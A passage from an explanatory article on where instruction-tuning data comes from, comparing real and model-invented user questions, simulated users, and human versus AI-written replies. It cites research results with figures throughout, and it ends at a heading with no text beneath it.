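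Model-invented prompts go back to Self-Instruct, which started from 175 human-written tasks. Alpaca produced 52,000 instructions from the same number of starting tasks, and WizardLM had GPT-3.5 rewrite existing instructions into harder ones, according to *From Real to Synthetic* (2025). A later method, Magpie, needs no starting tasks. Chat models receive text with markers that show whose turn it is. Magpie supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with something a user might write. The model then answers its own question.

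### From a persona to a training example

Without guidance, a model tends to invent easy questions. One remedy is to give it a persona, a short description of an imaginary person such as a hydrologist who models floods in river deltas, and ask what that person would want to know. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset this way in *PiKa*.

1. GPT-4o reads the persona and writes a request that would suit it, perhaps about calibrating a flood model when half the river gauges have failed. The pipeline uses each persona only once, to keep the requests varied.
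2. A filter removes requests that are unsafe, uninformative or too easy.
3. The model writes several replies to each remaining request, with some randomness so that they differ.
4. A reward model scores the replies. The best one becomes an SFT example, and the best and worst together form a preference pair for DPO.

The result was 30,000 SFT examples and 30,000 preference pairs. No person wrote any of the requests or replies, but people contributed indirectly through the reward model. It belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers used human annotators as well as AI judges.

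### Real questions against invented ones

To test whether real questions are better, one would keep the writer of the replies fixed and change only the questions. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took the first user message from each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed toxic conversations and duplicates, which left 453,889 instructions. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B each wrote a new reply to every instruction. In the paper's illustration of the difference in style, a real user types "write a python program that creates a sqlite3 file", while an invented Ruby developer in Magpie asks about "the best practices to follow while working with legacy code".

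Ma and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on these datasets and on Magpie's, then tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored their answers to 80 two-turn tasks from 1 to 10. Three models scored higher when trained on the real questions with Llama's replies than on the strongest Magpie set: Llama 3.1 8B (6.82 against 6.40), Gemma 2 9B (6.79 against 6.47) and Qwen 2.5 7B (7.10 against 5.61). OLMo 2 13B scored lower with the real questions (6.49 against 6.85). Its first-turn score was higher but its second-turn score was much lower, probably because that Magpie set contained multi-turn conversations and the real questions were all single messages.

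That Magpie set was also smaller, at 300,000 examples, and a smaller Llama model had written its replies. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with equal numbers of examples.

| Writer of the replies | Examples on each side | Magpie's questions | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B for Magpie, 405B for the real questions | 300,000 | 6.40 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B for both | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
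| Gemma 2 27B for both | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

When the same model wrote the replies in both datasets, training on real questions led to scores 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than training on Magpie's generated ones. Part of the setup favored the real questions regardless of who wrote them, because Ma and colleagues matched Magpie's 49,052 examples by keeping the highest-scoring ones from a pool about nine times as large. The test was also small, with 80 tasks. But the two comparisons agree, and the gap is large enough that differences in style seem unlikely to explain all of it.

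The replies mattered far more than the questions. The original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from 25 models dating from 2023 or earlier. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when Ma and colleagues trained it on the best of those replies, and 6.82 when they trained it on new replies to questions from the same source. That gain was about four times the gain from using real questions instead of Magpie's.

This bears directly on PiKa, which at first sight points to the opposite conclusion about real questions. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on their 30,000 examples and on several older datasets:

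| Training data | Examples | User's messages | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | Real users | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | Real users | 14.8% | 11.7% |
| Magpie-Pro | 300,000 | Model | 24.1% | 23.9% |
| PiKa | 30,000 | Model, with personas | 32.8% | 33.5% |

*(Win rates against versions of GPT-4.)*

PiKa even beat Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B, which scored 28.4% and 24.5% after training on more than ten million examples. But the real questions in ShareGPT and WildChat came with replies from older ChatGPT models, so the table mostly compares old replies with new ones and can't show that real questions are worse.

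GPT-4o was also the main judge, so preference leakage may have inflated PiKa's scores. With GPT-5 as judge, PiKa still led Magpie-Pro by 19.3% to 9.5% after adjustment for length, which suggests a real advantage, although both judges come from OpenAI. Without the length adjustment, PiKa led by only two points with GPT-4o as judge, and Magpie-Pro was slightly ahead with GPT-4.1-mini.

What PiKa does show is how much the difficulty of the questions matters. GPT-4o rated them 7.4 out of 10 for difficulty on average, against 2.7 for Magpie-Pro's. Yin and colleagues then trained on subsets of 10,000 examples. With easy requests from personas, the model won 15.0% of raw comparisons on AlpacaEval, about the same as without personas (15.5%). With expert-level requests it won 30.3%. So personas seem to help mainly by producing harder requests. (Harder requests probably also draw more detailed replies,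 so not all of the gain need come from the request itself.)

The two papers are therefore compatible. Real questions are better training data than the fairly easy ones a model produces unprompted, and deliberately difficult invented questions are much better than easy invented ones. Neither paper compares difficult real questions with difficult invented ones while keeping the writer of the replies the same. That experiment would provide better evidence about the value of human questions than either paper does.

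Human-written questions can also be useful after translation into another language. Ma and colleagues machine-translated their set of human-written questions into Japanese and had Gemma 2 27B answer them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench after training on this data, compared with 3.85 after training on a GPT-4-generated Japanese dataset about a ninth of the size. Models trained on the translated questions still lacked knowledge specific to Japanese culture, as would be expected if most of the questions came from English speakers.

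### From scripted dialogue to simulated users

A whole conversation is harder to invent than a single question, because each message has to respond to the one before. An early approach was to have one model write both sides at once. For *PLACES*, Chen, Papangelis and colleagues (2023) wrote ten short everyday conversations in about 45 minutes. They showed the model OPT-30B three of these at a time, with a new topic and a line or two of background, and it wrote 5,592 more.

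Crowdworkers rated these conversations about as natural as those in DailyDialog, an established human dataset (4.82 against 4.85 out of 5), and more interesting (4.13 against 3.44). Topical Chat, another human dataset, scored 4.55 for interest. Chen and colleagues then trained three versions of a small chatbot, each on the same amount of data from one of the three datasets, and had people talk to them. The versions differed significantly only in how interesting they were, and the one trained on Topical Chat scored highest. However, the generated conversations were chats between two imaginary friends, neither of whom was asking for help with a task.

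People who use AI agents for work behave differently. An agent is an assistant that can also use tools, for instance to run code or edit files. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 16,000 agent sessions, half from their own company's logs. Users sent more than one message in 76% of the sessions and explicitly corrected the agent in 39% of those.

Lv and colleagues generate conversations of this kind by starting with a real question from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model infers a persona who might have asked it, with an occupation, personality, level of technical skill and background knowledge. It then adds a task and a set of "memories", facts that the simulated user can reveal when asked. The simulated user talks to a working agent, which sees only the messages and the output of its tools. Fixed rules keep the user's messages short, limit them to one question at a time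 and make the user check the agent's results. Filters then remove failures, such as conversations in which the simulated user starts doing the agent's job, leaving about 6,300 conversations.

Lv and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on these conversations and another on the same amount of "replay" data made from logs of real users. They tested both models on 138 tasks, giving equal weight to efficiency, tool use, task completion and response quality.

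| Training of Qwen3.5-27B | Overall score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 76.2% | 70.6% |
| Replayed logs of real users | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Simulated users | 80.3% | 76.5% |

The gain from simulated users over no further training has a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 6.4 points. The 0.6-point loss from replay may well be noise. A second model, MiMo-V2-Flash, improved much more with simulated users, from 60.4% to 76.1%.

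Lv and colleagues attribute the weakness of replay to its fixed script. If a real user once wrote "you added up the wrong column" but a newer agent adds up the right one, the recorded complaint no longer makes sense, and a model trained on the exchange learns to apologise for a mistake it didn't make. The developer could keep the old agent's replies, but then the model learns to imitate an older and perhaps worse agent. A simulated user avoids both problems because each message it writes responds to what the agent has just done.

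That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in how they were produced and filtered. The simulated data also relies on human work, since every conversation started from a question that a real person had asked.

The benchmark may also favour the simulated data. Its users are simulated too, by Claude Opus 4.6, and they behave much like the ones in the training data, revealing what they want bit by bit and sometimes contradicting themselves. A model trained on simulated users has in effect practised the kind of conversation it is tested on. Lv and colleagues checked that their AI judge agreed with human scores, but this doesn't show that the simulated users behave like real ones. On held-out tasks from Claw-Eval, the agent benchmark they built theirs on, Qwen3.5-27B gained only 1.4 points, although MiMo-V2-Flash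 gained 10.1.

### When the simulated user is also the examiner

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading such a test can be. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen 2.5 3B, in conversation with different simulated users. One simulated user was a chat model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Everything else stayed the same, including the AI judges that supplied the rewards.

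They then tested each assistant with simulated users and real people. The 283 participants each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, and chose the better reply each time.

| Simulated user in training | Score with role-playing user | Score with user fine-tuned on real messages | Win rate over untrained assistant, real people |
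|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it was tested with that same user, but had no measurable effect for real people. Training with the fine-tuned user did improve the assistant for real people, with a 95% interval of 54.3% to 61.8%, and the resulting assistant beat the one trained with the role-player in 57.3% of comparisons. These figures come from a small assistant and three kinds of writing task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that human messages add something, because people judged the results and only the simulated user had changed.

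PersonaForge's users are more elaborate than this basic role-player, and such refinements help. Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Training with the basic role-player gave a win rate of 55.4% over the untrained assistant. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and a version with personas reached 61.3%. Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages raised it to 68.4%, although that simulator had an advantage because its training messages came from the same source as the test.

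Using a larger model for the role-player didn't make it significantly more useful, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did produce a better assistant. The gap between the role-player and the simulator was widest in creative writing and negligible in maths and coding, where the result depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

Logs of real users can be poor training data when replayed but still valuable for teaching a simulator how people write. The simulator can then respond to whatever the new assistant does.

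### What real users do that simulated ones don't

Chat models make odd users because their training has taught them to be helpful, thorough and clear. Real users often aren't. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a base model, Llama 3 8B, on the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, receives a general goal and writes what a user might say next, or ends the conversation. They compared it with GPT-4o in the role of a user:

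| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Word overlap with the stated goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| An AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation when a real user would have. When an assistant claimed not to know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked the simulated user for it, GPT-4o usually reverted to the assistant role and offered an answer, while UserLM-8b did not 94% of the time.

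Assistants do worse with the more realistic simulated user. On a set of maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Some of this drop may be because UserLM-8b passed on less of the information in the task than GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues didn't have real people attempt the same tasks, so the score with real users could lie between these two or outside them.

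An assistant's measured performance also depends on which real people the user simulator learned from. Suh and Chang trained user models on each of their seven datasets and had them all bring the same maths problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved 9.6% of the problems with the user model trained on WildChat and 26.8% with one trained on publicly shared chats. A simulator trained on real data reproduces the habits of a particular group of users, and there is no obvious reason to treat any one group as the standard.

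Newer chat models are still poor imitations of users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and an algorithm sorted these descriptions into 500 groups. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the shares of real and simulated conversations in each group, and $M$ the average of the two. The gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

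$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}[P\,\|\,M] + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}[Q\,\|\,M]$$

which is zero when the shares are identical. Two samples of real users with similar goals were 0.028 apart on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the general-purpose models, was 0.246 and 0.466 away from real users. On coding tasks it produced too few terse, businesslike messages and orders, and too many greetings, thanks and cheerful farewells. Part of the gap may come from the other side of the conversation, since the real users were talking to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and the simulated ones to a much newer model that probably gave them less to complain about.

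Imperfect simulators can still be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that strategies an assistant learned from imperfect simulated users carried over to people, even though people answered fewer of its questions, a difference the simulation didn't model. Training on specific habits can also improve simulators. In *MIMESIS* (2026), training on 13 categories of realistic user behaviour raised one measure of simulation quality from 73.9 to 80.2.

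Real conversations also contain much that isn't about the user. This matters for personalization, where a model infers facts about people from old chats and uses them in later replies. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract such facts from WildChat and from three AI-generated datasets. Annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. In others, the model mistook the content of a task for facts about the user, such as the career described in a fictional cover letter. Conversations written to display a persona contain less material that could lead to these errors.

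Even when annotators had picked out the relevant facts beforehand, they judged 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than generic ones. AI judges rated the same replies higher. The exact share is uncertain because the annotators were rating on behalf of strangers and agreed with one another only modestly.

Zhang and colleagues found that a random sample of real WildChat users was less diverse than two of the three AI-generated datasets, partly because many of the users asked only about code. The real users became the most diverse group only after filtering and deliberate selection.

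### Learning from users' corrections

Logs also record the user's reaction to the answer, which a list of questions lacks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat and found that in 26.5% of them the user tried a request again and added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. After the fifth turn, the figure was 83%.

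Jin and colleagues turned these corrections into preference pairs. If a user asked for more detail, for example, a model rewrote its earlier reply to add it, and the new version was marked as better than the old one. They then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs, together with a summary of each user's preferences from past conversations. To find out what the corrections added, they also trained a version on replies that the model had written from scratch, without seeing the old reply or the user's feedback.

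The test used later conversations from 100 WildChat users. An AI judge compared each model's reply with ChatGPT's original one and tried to predict which the user would prefer. Llama without this training won 32.5% of the time, the version trained on rewrites from scratch 46.3%, and the version trained with the users' corrections 52.0%. The corrections therefore added 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. On standard benchmarks, they added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 after adjustment for length, and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. The reason may be that corrections mostly teach a model what particular users want in the middle of a conversation, while those benchmarks consist largely of single requests from strangers.

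Ten people also compared the models' replies and preferred the version trained on corrections over the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the version trained on rewrites from scratch, so this result can't confirm the 5.7-point difference.

The corrections needed heavy filtering because some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. Without a reward model to remove bad rewrites, the gain over the untrained model in the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Variety among the users also helped. Conversations from 1,268 people trained a better model than the same amount of data from ten.

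Jin and colleagues also report that feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback came from simulated users, because no public log of people correcting a model's reasoning existed. The simulated users pointed to the faulty step, which human annotators had marked in an older dataset, but did not say how to fix it.

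## Who writes the assistant's replies

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, models had written even the older, weaker replies. At the start of 2023, however, developers who wanted good replies still relied on people to write them. Two projects from that year help explain why this changed.

### A thousand careful replies

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. People had written the replies, though mostly for other purposes. The examples included 400 answers from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), 200 wikiHow articles, 150 creative pieces from a Reddit forum and 50 items from an older collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves, in a uniform tone. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long, in the first person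 or full of references to other answers, since an assistant wouldn't write like that.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other models. They tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 AI-generated examples. In 43% of cases they rated LIMA's reply as good as GPT-4's or better. (That figure includes ties, so GPT-4 still won 57% of the time.)

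Zhou and colleagues explain the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from the first round of training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough, and their quality should matter more than their number. In a smaller test, they trained one 7B model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's replies half a point higher on a six-point scale.

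None of this shows that people write better replies than models do. Besides who wrote the replies, LIMA and Alpaca differ in their questions, the number of examples and how carefully those examples were selected. Alpaca's replies also came from an early model.

Meta's Llama 2 team informally compared human-written replies with a model's. They set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, commissioned better ones from paid annotators, and stopped after collecting 27,540. They then checked 180 of the human-written replies against samples from the model trained on this data and found that the model's were often just as good. They therefore shifted their effort from collecting written replies to having people judge them, and eventually collected about 1.4 million human comparisons.

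The team reasoned that writers vary a lot, so a model that imitates them learns from their worst replies as well as their best. It also can't become much better than the most skilled of them. People are more consistent as judges, and can recognise a better reply than they could have written. The team's own review of 180 examples is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact result.

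Lambert dates the wider shift to AI-written training data to the arrival of models as good as GPT-4, since earlier ones were too unreliable to write it without close supervision. The volume of text needed is now also a reason to use AI. He puts Alpaca at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of AI-written reasoning, at about 10 billion. At 1,000 words an hour, people would need roughly seven million hours to write as much as OpenThoughts 3 contains.

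Developers now combine and extend such collections. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned mainly on the existing Nemotron datasets, with further collected and AI-generated examples. To teach the model to use tools, the developers had a preliminary model attempt tasks, found the decisions where it tended to go wrong, and produced corrected continuations for similar situations. Reinforcement learning produces even more model-written replies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks.

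### Human and AI answers to the same questions

A fair comparison keeps the questions fixed and changes only the writer of the answers. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, made this comparison on five datasets that contained human-written solutions or explanations. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same training questions, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on each set of answers. The first three tasks below had 1,000 training questions each, and programming had fewer.

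| Task | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4's answers | Llama 2, human answers | Llama 2, GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

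*(Share of test questions answered correctly.)*

GPT-4's answers led to a higher score in all ten comparisons, and Claude's in nine. Llama's gains from GPT-4 on the two programming tests amount to about two problems on one and one problem on the other, which is too few to be meaningful on their own. Mistral's gains in maths are far too large to be due to chance.

The human answers also helped surprisingly little. Mistral scored 41.3% on grade-school maths before any of this training, and 1,000 human solutions added only two points. Training it on human algebra solutions lowered its grade-school maths score to 26.4%, while training it on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised the score to 55.3%.

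One of the algebra problems is to find the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution applies the distance formula in one line, followed by a note that 8, 15 and 17 form a Pythagorean triple. GPT-4's solution gives the theorem and the formula, then substitutes the numbers step by step.

Two features of the experiment may have put the human answers at a disadvantage. Mistral and Llama 2 were chat models that already wrote like assistants, so training on terse textbook solutions pulled them away from a style that worked. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the model's own unchanged. This may make an unfamiliar style harder to learn.

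### Perplexity and familiarity

Ren and colleagues suspected that the style itself was the problem. To measure how unfamiliar a reply is to a model, they used perplexity, which is low when the model would have found each next token probable. For a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Suppose the reply is "The distance is 17" and each word is one token. If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the perplexity is 1.6, as if the model were choosing among 1.6 equally likely tokens at each step. Another reply, "Hence we get 17", might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which give a perplexity of 4.7.

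The logarithm of the perplexity is the loss per token that SFT minimises. It is 0.48 for the first reply and 1.55 for the second, and nearly half of the second figure comes from the word "Hence". Much of the effect of training on the second reply would therefore be to make the model more likely to write "Hence", which has nothing to do with distances. This is one plausible reason why a model learns a task better from text close to what it would have written, an effect Ren and colleagues call familiarity.

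The AI answers had lower perplexity than the human ones for both models. This is only a correlation, so the researchers then had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions into a low-perplexity set and a high-perplexity set with the same meaning. Mistral scored 30.3% in algebra after training on the low-perplexity set and 23.1% after training on the high-perplexity set. In grade-school maths it scored 60.0% and 54.7%. Paraphrasing an answer until it looks odd may also make it less clear, but the low-perplexity versions also did better with Claude's answers and with Llama 2.

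The follow-up paper, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025), found that repetition easily distorts perplexity. Repetitive text is predictable, so padding an answer lowers its perplexity even if the model would never pad its own answers that way. On one set of commonsense questions, deliberately redundant answers had a perplexity of 4.5 for Mistral, compared with 6.3 for good, direct answers from GPT-4o.

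Their replacement, self-aligned perplexity, first shows the model one of its own answers:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{self}}(\hat{y}_i) = \text{PPL}\big(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the model's own answer to } x_{i+1}\big)$$

Self-aligned perplexity scores a candidate reply after showing the model an example and telling it to follow the example's style. The example answers a different question, so the model can't copy its content. A reply scores badly if it departs from how this particular model reasons. On grade-school maths, ordinary perplexity favoured Claude's direct answers over its step-by-step ones (1.96 against 2.09), but Mistral scored 62.7% after training on the step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on the direct ones. Self-aligned perplexity correctly favoured the step-by-step answers.

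Using this measure to choose how to generate answers improved results modestly. Accuracy averaged 64.2% across all tasks, 0.7 points higher than always using Claude's direct answers. On tasks where more training data made a clear difference, the rank correlation between the measure and actual results was only 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The choice among AI-written answers can matter as much as the choice between human and AI ones. On a tool-use task, a Qwen model scored 45.7% when trained on answers generated one way and 33.9% when trained on answers generated another way.

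The follow-up again found human explanations less effective than AI-written ones. Training on correct answers without explanations sometimes worked better on the task itself than training on AI-written reasoning, but it reduced performance on other tasks more.

### Are the AI answers simply more correct?

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correctness explains the advantage by training models on AI solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. If correctness explains it, these solutions should make poor training data. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B solve each training problem 64 times and sorted the solutions by final answer. They then fine-tuned base models on the wrong solutions, the right ones or the human ones. In a further version, Gemma paraphrased the human solutions under instructions to add no detail.

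| Test | Model | Human | AI, wrong answer | AI, right answer | Human, paraphrased by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% | – |
| Grade-school maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% | – |
| Competition maths | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| Competition maths | Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% | 37% |
| Programming | Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
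| Programming | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% | 45% |
| Programming | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% | 46% |

*(Each figure is the best score that the model reached on the test during training, which flatters every column.)*

Training on wrong AI solutions gave better results than training on correct human ones in every row of the table, so better accuracy can't be the main reason for the AI advantage. The pattern also holds for base models, which weakens the objection that Ren and colleagues had started from chat models.

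A wrong final answer often follows mostly sound work. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten solutions with the right answer had fundamental flaws. In one of those four, Gemma had to count the allowed ways to choose four school courses. It counted some cases twice but still reached the correct total of nine.

Errors matter a good deal when they are in the reasoning itself. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with good ones. Gemma 2 2B's score in competition maths fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. Training on human solutions gave 17%. At the start of training, the loss was 0.59 on the flawed solutions, 0.57 on the good AI ones and 0.86 on the human ones. The flawed solutions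 were therefore worse training data than the human ones, even though they were closer to what the model already predicted.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes experiments that trained very small models from scratch on artificial maths problems. Models trained on written reasoning swapped between unrelated problems never produced a valid chain of reasoning, but still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. Models trained on the standard, unswapped data also showed a gap between right answers and valid reasoning, which widened as problems became harder than those in training.

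Together with the results of Chandra and colleagues, this suggests that a model can learn from sound steps with a wrong answer, or from a right answer with irrelevant steps, but does badly when both are wrong. The two sets of experiments differ too much for this to be more than a guess. Either way, a right answer in training data is weak evidence of good reasoning in the steps that accompany it.

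### More steps, a uniform style or closeness to the model

AI solutions are usually longer and explain more than human ones, and this is the traditional explanation for why they work as training data. Ren and colleagues tested it in 2024 by asking GPT-4 for extra detail. Mistral scored 30.2% after training on GPT-4's direct algebra answers, which averaged 329 tokens, but only 23.9% after training on its step-by-step answers, which averaged about 450. Human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded were longer still, and training on them gave a score of 22.3%.

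They also had Mistral answer the training questions itself and told GPT-4 to correct the mistakes while changing as little as possible. These corrected answers averaged 134 tokens across the five tasks, compared with 165 for GPT-4's own. Mistral learned about as much from them, scoring 31.4% in algebra and 56.2% in grade-school maths. The amount of explanation therefore can't account for these results, though some explanation surely helps compared with none.

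Uniformity is harder to rule out. Hundreds of people wrote the Stack Exchange answers in LIMA, while a single model would write all its replies in much the same way. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, took questions from LIMA and from Stack Exchange's programming sites and compared the human replies with two AI versions. In one, a model rewrote the human reply and kept its meaning. In the other, it answered from scratch. They fine-tuned one model for programming and another for general questions:

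| Writer of the replies | Programming: correctness of replies | Programming: tests passed | General: correctness of replies | General: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.70 | 26.6% | 4.14 | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting people's replies | 3.70 | 29.8% | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5, from scratch | 3.45 | 31.0% | 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, from scratch | 1.70 | 26.4% | 3.48 | 6.2% |

*(GPT-4 scored the correctness of the training replies. The last column gives win rates against a version of GPT-4, adjusted for length, with Llama 3 70B as judge.)*

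Rewriting the human programming answers left their correctness unchanged and improved the fine-tuned model by about three points. It also made their form much more uniform, reducing the variation between replies by two thirds on one measure of vocabulary. Li and colleagues conclude that consistency helps when quality is similar, and they built a tool that selects the most consistent examples from a mixed dataset. In the best case, training a model on the 0.7% of a dataset that the tool selected worked as well as training it on all of it.

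However, a rewrite by GPT-3.5 is also closer to what another language model would write, so this experiment can't separate the effect of uniformity from the effect of closeness. Training on replies from a single human writer with a strong personal style would separate them, because those replies would be uniform but unfamiliar to the model. None of these studies did this.

Closeness has the most direct support. In one of the 2024 experiments, Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style without help from a stronger model. Training on the rewrites that kept the right answer, about three quarters of the set, raised its score in grade-school maths from 43.4% to 51.0%. Training on correct answers it had written without seeing the human ones brought it to only 44.9%. On commonsense questions, training on its own answers worked much worse than training on the human explanations (58.6% against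 68.0%), because it had often picked the right option for a bad reason. So Mistral benefited from the human content, but learned more from it when it was reworded in Mistral's own style.

Closeness also matters when no person is involved. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) describes models that handle both images and text, trained to solve jigsaw puzzles. Models trained on reasoning generated by the model itself retained more of their earlier knowledge than those trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, which had a higher perplexity.

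Lower perplexity can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiments by Chandra and colleagues, paraphrasing the human solutions with AI lowered their perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87 but raised Gemma 2 9B's score by seven points. The paraphrases may also have helped by being more uniform or by ordering the steps more clearly.

Nearly all this evidence comes from maths and programming, and from models with at most 13 billion parameters. It doesn't apply when a developer wants a model to learn an unfamiliar style, for example by fine-tuning it on an author's books.

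The closest possible reply is one that the student model writes itself, and many developers now train on exactly that. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply and a stronger teacher model assesses every token of it. As Lambert explains, the signal for a token $a_t$ that follows the text $s_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes more probable. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the signal is −3.4. Finished replies by a teacher or a person don't contain the student's own mistakes, so training on them never shows the student how to continue after making one. With this method, the student makes its usual mistakes and gets a correction where each one occurs. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro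 among the models trained with newer forms of distillation.

### A teacher's style without its knowledge

Replies written by a model can also pass on traits that a developer doesn't want or can't see. In a well-known 2023 study, researchers at Berkeley fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies. Crowdworkers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but the small models closed little or none of the gap on tests of knowledge and ability that the training replies didn't cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters mistook for competence.

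The last row of Li and colleagues' table shows much the same thing. Llama 2 13B's general replies were clearly less correct than the human ones, but the model trained on them had more than three times the win rate of the model trained on human replies. A developer who relied on that win rate would have chosen the least accurate replies in the table. The judge was Llama 3 70B, so preference leakage or a family bias may have raised the win rate. In programming, where tests check the result, Llama's poor replies gave no advantage.

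If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, human-written replies have a similar limit, since a few thousand of them can't teach a model much that it didn't already know. But AI-written replies are cheap enough to produce in billions of tokens, and at that volume they can teach specific skills, as the large reasoning datasets do.

### Hidden traits

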